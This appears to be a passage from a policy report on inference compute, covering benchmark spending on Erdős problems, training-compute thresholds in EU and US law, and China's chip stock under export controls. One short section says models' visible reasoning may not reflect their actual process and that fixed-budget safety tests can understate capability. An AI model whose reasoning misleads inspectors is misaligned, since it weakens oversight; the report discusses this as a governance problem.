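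GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one at a cost of $218 and the other at $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
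| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Extra spending clearly helped with problems 1, 548 and 571, since every success on them cost more than $300. It did not help with most of the others. If Astra had an average chance of 2% per attempt on the 56 unsolved problems, all 172 attempts would fail only about 3% of the time. The real chance was probably lower, so an operator would need more than 50 further attempts, on average, to get one success.

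All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $37,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches the intended $300 per problem, because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time and the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about half as expensive. At Astra's prices, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. With this larger budget, Astra also solved problem 1 in the benchmark run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score. In effect, spending about six times as much raised the number of solved problems from three to five.

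This isn't a proper measurement of how results grow with spending, because the extra attempts used different budgets and agent software. Also, when the model had spent $300 in the mispriced run, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores too. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep known result from scratch. A model could find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

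Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. AI could thus solve some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve a few weeks earlier, but without a common budget, the effect of a better model can't be separated from the effect of more computation.

### Where extra computation stops helping

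A reliable checker matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers will be correct, and more attempts won't change that share. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so the Erdős test avoids this problem, but most work has no such checker.

Feedback had a large effect in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was correct, but only 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9 points may overstate the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was right. When they instead counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced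 it with a worse one.

The best way to use a compute budget also depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Ten short runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, presumably because each run had too few tokens to finish a difficult problem. Measuring only one way of using the budget could therefore underestimate what the same computation can achieve.

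A good base model still matters when more compute is spent on inference. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released together. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more, possibly because the task was easy enough for it. Across the benchmarks he studied, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, though that number has generally been higher for newer models.

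Even within one field, spending more can improve performance on some tasks but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems. Success on the attack benchmark rose with both the money spent and the tokens used. On the defence benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and agents that spent more didn't necessarily do better. Most models stopped improving on the attack benchmark after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800.

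### Why adding FLOP gives the wrong answer

The sum of training and inference FLOP is a poor measure of what a model can do on a task, because it barely changes with the compute spent on that task. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on a task of 10,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁸ on one of 10 million tokens. Giving a task a thousand times as many tokens therefore raises the sum by only 0.00002%, although it may let the model solve much harder problems.

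Adding up the inference compute for all users is also a poor measure of capability, because the total can rise when a developer uses compute less efficiently. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute can replace nine tenths of the inference, the developer could use 10 zettaFLOP for each and give its users the same performance. The first plan would total 101 zettaFLOP and the second 20, so judging by the raw sum would make the first seem about five times as capable.

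Because the trade works in multiples, a combined measure needs logarithms:

score = w × log₁₀(training compute) + (1 − w) × log₁₀(inference compute per task)

The exchange rate r determines the training weight w. A tenfold cut in training lowers the score by w, and r orders of magnitude of extra inference raise it by (1 − w) × r. These changes cancel out when w = r/(1 + r). With r = 1, training and inference have equal weight, and with r = 2, training gets two thirds of the weight.

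The inference term has to count compute per task. If it counted the total for all users, a developer could raise its score just by finding more customers, and the measure would again reflect volume of work as well as capability.

The logarithmic form fits the evidence better than a raw sum, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also derive a linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of inference compute from their theoretical model. The weights are hard to choose, however. Suppose developer A trained its model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per task, while developer B trained with 10²⁴ and uses 10¹⁷ per task. The developers are equal if r = 2, and B is ahead if r = 1. On a task where extra tokens don't help, A is ahead. The ranking can therefore change with the kind of task. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also warn that considering model size, data and inference tokens only in fixed combinations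 can hide more efficient choices.

The formula also puts no limit on the trade, so it implies that a weak model could reach any level of ability given enough tokens. The 172 failed attempts on the Erdős problems are a reason to doubt that. A combined score is useful for comparing systems on one type of task, within the range of budgets tested.

### One fleet, many short tasks or a few long ones

A chip total alone can't show whether an operator runs fewer, longer tasks or more, shorter ones. Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents, uses half of them for inference at 10% of peak speed, and runs a model with 100 billion active parameters. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit arithmetic, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds.

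500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 10% × 31.5 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP per year

1.6 × 10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 100 billion) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens per year

| Tokens per task | Tasks per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 billion |
| 2.5 million | 3.2 billion |
| 10 million | 800 million |
| 50 million | 160 million |
| 1 billion | 8 million |

The fleet could do about 100 tasks a year for every person on Earth at 10,000 tokens per task, but only one a year for every ten people at 10 million.

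AISI's results suggest what the company would gain in return. If the fleet ran only hacking tasks and every task used its full budget, it could attempt 3.2 billion two-hour tasks or 160 million 14-hour tasks, which equals 6.4 billion or 2.2 billion hours of human work. The larger budget would let the company do work that was previously out of reach but would cut the total hours of work by about two thirds.

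These figures are rough, and the number of long tasks could be higher or lower than the table shows. At the 8-bit peak, the same 10% utilisation would give twice as many tokens. AISI's budgets also include text that an agent sends again at every step, most of which a server can take from its cache. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the extra attention computation and larger KV caches that long tasks need.

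### How much to spend on training and on inference

The exchange rate also determines how a developer should divide its compute. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time were training models on around 10 trillion tokens, and a training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, so training a model took about as much compute as a year of inference. Epoch AI argued that this similarity was not a coincidence.

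Suppose a developer spends T on training and I on serving a fixed number of tasks. Raising training compute by 1% costs 0.01 × T. At an exchange rate of r, this lets the developer cut inference by about r%, which saves 0.01 × r × I. If the saving is larger than the cost, the developer should train more, and if it is smaller, it should train less. The cheapest division is the one where

T = r × I

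Training should therefore get a share of r/(1 + r) of the compute, the same as its weight in the combined score. That share is half when r = 1 and two thirds when r = 2. In Epoch AI's example for r = 2, a developer splits 300 zettaFLOP equally between training and inference. If it raises training from 150 to 189 and cuts inference from 150 to 95, performance stays the same but the total falls to 283.

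The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate. The exchange rates in Villalobos and Atkinson's work are mostly between 1 and 2, which puts the best share for training between 50% and 67%. Spending ten times as much compute on one use as on the other would be best only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10.

The argument depends on the developer still being able to trade training compute for inference compute and the reverse. Once it has made its model as small as it can without losing quality, more training may no longer reduce the cost of inference, and inference could come to use most of its compute. The developer also has to predict demand before it trains the model. If it gets ten times as many customers as it expected, it will spend far more on inference than it planned, and it would have done better to spend more on training. Epoch AI also leaves out the falling price of computation,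 which makes later inference cheaper than training today, and memory bandwidth limits, which make a FLOP of inference more expensive than a FLOP of training.

OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 doesn't clearly confirm the argument, because most of the R&D half probably went to experiments, which the argument doesn't cover. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than three times as much on inference as on its final training runs, which is within the factor of ten that Epoch AI predicted but well short of equal spending.

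## Training-compute thresholds when inference raises performance

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York single out models by the number of FLOP used to train them. None of these laws counts the compute later used to run them. A model just below the threshold therefore stays below it whether it uses ten thousand tokens on a task or ten million, even if the extra tokens let it solve much harder problems.

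### The thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

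American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP. Toby Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a revenue test. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold and required companies to report on models above it until the next administration revoked the order.

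### What counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In general, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the scope guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the known version. That may be a slip, but it could also mean that the Commission has revised them.)

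| Computation | Does it count under the 2025 guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
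| Safety tests and exploratory research | No |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Not named, but almost certainly yes |
| Inference for users | No |

The guidelines cover any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, which includes reinforcement learning even though they don't name it. Rollouts are also much like private synthetic data, because the model generates them for its own training. If it generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

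Compute used to answer users doesn't count toward the total because the Act covers only activities that improve the model before deployment, and answering users doesn't change the model. That compute might count later if the developer trained on the logged answers, since they would then be private synthetic data.

Because the count excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model, a model trained on the parent's output can stay below the threshold. Suppose a parent with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is about half the threshold, even if training the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the developer kept only a tenth of the generated text, the parent would have to generate 100 trillion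 tokens, which alone would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. Models close to the threshold can therefore be misclassified even without any extra inference.

When a developer trains its own model further, the new computation is added to the model's total, even after release. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴. A company could teach a model to make better use of inference and stay well below this threshold, since some improvements after pre-training use less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

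### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord first made the case against these thresholds in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His argument depends on four claims:

1. Laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability.
2. Extra inference can replace training compute at an affordable cost.
3. Developers or users of models below the line will take advantage of this.
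4. The line will therefore miss dangerous systems.

He offered a rule of thumb for the second claim, in which OOM stands for orders of magnitude:

effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of inference

With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a gain of 2.8 orders of magnitude in effective training compute. Ord concluded in February 2025 that this threatened to "break" the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. By October he wrote only that it complicated their use, and that governments did not necessarily have to abandon them.

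Ord argued that training compute was becoming a weaker stand-in for capability because larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains, possibly for lack of good data. He asked what would happen if pre-training stayed at about the level of GPT-4. Eight months later he used GPT-5 as the plateau instead, so it was always uncertain whether pre-training had stalled.

Ruiloba Portilla wrote the most detailed reply during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though he notes that his views aren't necessarily MIRI's. The team has a particular interest in whether thresholds work because it has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the top scores required large amounts of both training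 and inference compute.

This doesn't refute Ord, who compares a smaller model on a large inference budget with a larger model on a small one. In Ruiloba Portilla's own GPQA comparison, models with less training compute made up a tenfold gap by using more tokens. Both can be right, and the implications for the law depend on its purpose.

A training-compute threshold still works fairly well for overseeing the most capable systems, because the developers of the largest models can also buy more inference. The EU's approach is similar. The AI Act focuses on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A threshold is less suited to catching every system that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a certain kind of network, because a model below the threshold may still be able to do it.

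Ord acknowledged that many methods of replacing training with inference reach a point where more inference no longer helps. He expected developers to keep raising that limit, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among models from every half-year he studied, and the gain per token showed no consistent trend. He concluded that these limits slightly weaken Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performing like one trained with 10²⁷. His evidence is thin because few public test results exist for each combination of training compute, token budget and release date. His analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a way to pick the right answer, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the widest tradeoff between training and inference compute.

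Whether the cost is affordable depends mostly on the number of tasks. Someone who cares about only a few tasks can pay many times the usual cost for each.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an Artificial Analysis index of tests falls about 73-fold a year. This compares the cheapest models that reach the score at different dates, so part of the fall comes from better models rather than from the same model getting cheaper to run. His estimates vary widely with the method, and one that excludes an outlier gives 27-fold.

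A company that can afford huge inference budgets can usually also afford to train above the training-compute threshold, and it has a financial reason to do so. If it has many customers, a larger training run soon pays for itself by reducing the computation each task needs. Such a developer would stay below the threshold only if the duties that apply above it cost more than the extra inference. Training below the threshold and relying on inference could still make sense for a company with few customers or few tasks.

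The argument holds even if no developer deliberately avoids the law. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it for as long as they can pay for the compute. The AI Act places the duties mainly on the company that released the model, which may not know how much compute people use to run it.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine more closely. A threshold used this way doesn't have to measure danger accurately, as long as it misses few dangerous models. The AI Act partly follows this design. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

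The correction for models above the threshold works better than the one for models below it. A developer knows its own model and has good reason to challenge an unwarranted classification. But developers have no duty to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold, so the Commission has to find it independently or rely on an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission also needs good criteria for designation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

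The EU's training-compute threshold may currently cover too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon cross it, that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would leave the Commission with fewer models to supervise, but the strongest models below the new threshold would need less extra inference to perform dangerous tasks than those below the current one.

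### Inference used during training

Ord treats inference that developers use to build better models as a separate case. A developer can use long reasoning to generate answers from a model, then train a new model to give the same answers without it. Repeating these steps, which is called iterated distillation and amplification, may keep improving the model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the choices of the stronger combination of network and search. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

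Ord says it is "not at all clear" that the method would work for language models. He warns that progress could stop early or require ever larger models, and he had seen no laboratory use the method successfully. Ruiloba Portilla considers the method a harder problem for thresholds than extra inference at deployment, but his evidence is indirect. He shows that developers are building models smaller than the budget-optimal size and that inference is getting cheaper. Both trends would make training data cheaper to generate, but developers would want small, cheap models for their customers anyway.

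This use of inference counts as training compute, so it can push a model over the EU threshold. If the developer keeps training the same network, as DeepMind did, the compute from every round counts. If it trains a new model in each round, the exclusion for parent models seems to apply. Ten rounds of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then use 5 × 10²⁵ in total, but the final model might count as only 5 × 10²⁴. The Commission could object that the earlier rounds also contributed to the final model's capabilities, since the guidelines' general test is whether compute contributes to a model's capabilities.

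Even a correct compute count gives the public little information about models that a company uses only internally. Ord points out that the EU's duties apply only to models on the EU market. Developers who plan a release should notify the Commission before the main training run if they expect to exceed the compute threshold. Internal use counts as being on the market only if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build its successor probably meets neither condition, although it could be the company's most capable model.

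### Safety tests and hidden reasoning

*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies three problems for rules that focus on training. The first, which it calls threshold decoupling, is the problem Ord describes. The other two also affect models above the training-compute threshold.

A safety test at a fixed inference budget can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because users may later run the model for longer or with better software. The resulting error could be large. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models could handle tasks seven times as long when given a larger token budget.

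The other problem is that models now do more of their work in reasoning that developers may hide. An inspector who sees only the final answer can't tell how the model reached it, and even visible reasoning doesn't always reflect the actual process. *The Inference Gap* argues that AI agents make all three problems worse. It proposes capability tests that account for the inference budget, and records of the reasoning in regulated uses. Such records would help investigators after an incident, but they are only as reliable as the reasoning they contain, and they wouldn't identify which models need oversight.

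### A model below the line with a thousandfold budget

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American ones. The model has 100 billion active parameters and normally uses 10,000 tokens per task. Someone then raises its budget to 10 million tokens per task. The table shows how much training compute a model limited to 10,000 tokens would need to perform equally well.

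| Effect of the larger budget | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| Extra tokens don't help | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The gain stops at ten times the training compute | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ord's rule of thumb holds throughout | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The middle row uses the limit that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for repeated attempts when checking answers takes substantial resources. On Ord's rule, the model would need only 2.7 times its normal inference budget to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and 72 times to match one trained with 10²⁶. A thousandfold budget could therefore take it well past the performance of both models on some tasks and make no difference on others.

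Each long task takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 5.6 hours on one H100 at 10% of its peak speed. The next table shows the costs for three users at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the rental prices that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5.

| User | Long tasks | Inference compared with training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 100 | 0.004% | $800 to $1,700 |
| State | 1 million | 40% | $8 million to $17 million |
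| Company | 100 million a year | 40 times | $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion a year |

An individual could afford this if a hosting company ran the model and batched the requests with other customers'. On privately rented chips, with one request at a time, utilisation could fall to about 0.3%, and each task would cost $280 to $560. Ord warns that more models could become useful to someone who needs good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon. A training threshold doesn't limit this user. The risk probably grows faster for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, than for laboratory work, where checking an answer takes an experiment.

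A state could use an AI model to search a large amount of software for flaws for less than the price of a fighter jet. The EU threshold wouldn't restrict this, because a government that runs a model for its own agencies isn't supplying it commercially. The same government could also train a model far above the threshold without triggering the EU's duties, so the shift to inference doesn't cause this gap. The government's access to chips matters more than the threshold.

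The objection to Ord's third claim is strongest for the company. At Ord's exchange rate, using ten times the training compute would let it cut inference compute about 27-fold. It would then use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 7.5 × 10²⁴ a year for inference, reducing the first year's total by nearly three quarters. This plan would put its model above the EU threshold but below the American ones, so the company could make the full reduction without falling under California's rules.

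### Alternatives to a training threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold, but lowering it far enough would impose the strictest duties on hundreds of small models that pose little risk. By Ord's rule, catching every model that could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model when given a thousand times the inference compute would require a threshold of about 8 × 10²² FLOP. That is below the 10²³ FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, a figure it chose because it is typical of models with only a billion parameters.

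Ord considers a two-part threshold that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models above about 10²⁴ FLOP that have been trained to use large inference budgets. It would cover the model in the example if that model had been through reasoning training. He notes that this would make the rule more complex and less clear. Because reasoning training has become common, requiring it might also exclude few models above 10²⁴ FLOP, in which case the effective threshold would be close to that level.

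Regulators could measure capability directly by testing models at stated inference budgets, large enough to show what a determined user could achieve. According to Ord, the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties, already requires them to take inference into account. He adds that the EU could also use such tests to decide which models to cover, while California would have to change its law to do so.

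A useful test would report results at several budgets and show whether the score was still rising at the largest. It would also have to state the number of attempts, the tools and whether the model was told which answers were wrong, since these all affect the result. The largest budget could reflect what a likely attacker can spend, perhaps $1,000 per task for an individual and far more for a state. At $1,000 per run, a hundred tasks with ten runs each would cost up to $1 million, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests as software improved.

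The main drawback of testing models directly is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and no regulator can test every model. Regulators still need a simpler measure to decide which models to test first. They can use training compute for this, especially if they also check public test scores for models below the compute threshold.

A rule could cover companies instead of models, with a threshold on revenue or spending. Ord suggests that the lack of information about internal models strengthens the case for this. A company above the threshold would have to report on everything it builds, including models it never releases, and couldn't avoid its duties by splitting training into rounds. Spending of that size would also be hard to hide.

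But a revenue threshold can exclude important developers. Z.ai spent far more on R&D compute in early 2025 than it earned, so it would fall below a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue but above one of $100 million in annual compute spending. A spending threshold would also cover a company that spends heavily on inference and little on training. It would still exclude an individual with an open-weight model, and it would need frequent adjustment as the price of computation changed.

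If a regulator added the inference compute spent on one task to a model's training compute, the total would barely change. A formula like Ord's gives inference enough weight, but then the same model can be above the threshold for one task and below it for another. Forethought describes this as a shift from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of them.

For models that run only on the developer's own service, a regulator could avoid this by using the largest inference budget the developer offers. A company that wanted to sell a thousandfold budget would have to count it before release. With open-weight models, the developer sets no maximum, so the regulator would have to assume one. Assuming a tenfold budget would put the example model at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the American threshold, while assuming a thousandfold budget would put it at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold.

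## National chip totals and export controls

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Supporters and critics of American export controls both use shares like these in their arguments. But both the shares and the export rules are based mainly on chips' peak arithmetic speed, and China owns many chips that are slow at arithmetic but well suited to running models.

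### Location, ownership and access

Epoch AI estimated the shares from customs records and data on domestic production, so China's 10% includes the chips it makes itself. The summary doesn't give a unit for "AI compute", but the unit is probably the 8-bit H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI uses in its other chip databases.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at a larger data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Site comparisons matter most for large training runs, which are easiest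 to run in one place.

Earlier national estimates used other units and covered other chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* added up the 16-bit speed of the large systems in its dataset and put the United States at about 75% of the total and China at 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems.

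In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad. Its count is also in 8-bit H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's compute | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 |
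| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |

Chips located in China total 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 10%. Counting by access adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, in Malaysia for example, and raises the share to 14%. Counting by ownership gives another total. Epoch AI assigns chips to Chinese owners mostly by product, for example by treating chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the export rules as Chinese-owned, and it leaves out smuggled chips.

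ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from the computing needed to train and serve China's models. He got about the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. When prosecutors accused executives at the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

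Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records provide some indirect evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's own figures measure computing power in 16-bit arithmetic. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a total of 788 exaFLOP/s (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s at 16 bits, and a forecast of 1,037 exaFLOP/s, or about 1.05 million H100s, for the end of that year. The forecast is well below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, though official totals may not include smuggled chips.

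### TPP and performance density

The US Commerce Department's first AI chip controls, in October 2022, set limits on arithmetic speed and on the bandwidth of links between chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before a new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) stopped the sales.

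The 2023 rule relies on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, which explains the factor of 2. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. This makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,950, below the limit of 4,800, but its performance density would be the same.

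Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 also need a licence if their density is 1.6 or more. For chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the density threshold is 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density is 2.9, so it fell just outside the rule.

If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the export rules use the highest value. A GB200 has a TPP of 40,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A GB300 also has 40,000 at 8 bits, but 60,000 at 4 bits. The GB300 therefore counts as 3.8 H100s under the export rules and 2.5 in Epoch AI's totals.

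Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory. This left Nvidia free to give the H20 fast memory, which matters most in decode.

### The weight of an H20

ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s. They make up three quarters of the country's legally imported AI chips, but each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the national total. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this weight is misleading, because the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving models.

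The H20's memory bandwidth is commonly quoted as 4 terabytes (TB) per second, about 120% of the H100's 3.35, but this figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, the roofline model from earlier shows when each chip is faster. At 16 bits, arithmetic becomes the limit when the H100 processes about 300 tokens each time it reads the parameters, compared with 37 for the H20. The table leaves out the time spent reading KV caches.

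| Tokens processed per reading of the parameters | H20 speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 37 | 1.2 |
| 44 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.44 |
| 300 or more | 0.15 |

The weight of 0.15 suits training and prefill, and the weight of 1.2 suits decode with small batches. With mixture-of-experts models, the H20 has the advantage even in fairly large batches. In a model with the proportions of Kimi K2.6, each token uses about 3% of the parameters, so in a batch of 1,000 users each parameter is used for only 32 tokens on average. With 8-bit or 16-bit parameters, the H20 would keep its advantage in batches of up to about 1,400 users.

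National totals depend heavily on whether chips are weighted by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. China's H20s provide about 1% of the world's AI computing measured by 8-bit arithmetic, but 8% to 9% measured by memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million chips have 4 TB per second each, or 6 million TB per second combined, compared with Epoch AI's world total of 68 to 75 million.

Neither share accurately describes a whole inference service. A company with only H20s would process long new prompts slowly, but its H20s would be much more useful if it also had faster chips for prefill.

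### How memory entered the rules

In December 2024, the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to an AI chip's processor and determine most of its memory bandwidth. Chinese companies such as Huawei need it to build their own AI chips, so the rule limits their chip production in addition to the earlier limits on which chips they can buy.

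In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so a low TPP was no longer enough to avoid it. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its next full quarter, and that its H20 sales fell by $4 billion.

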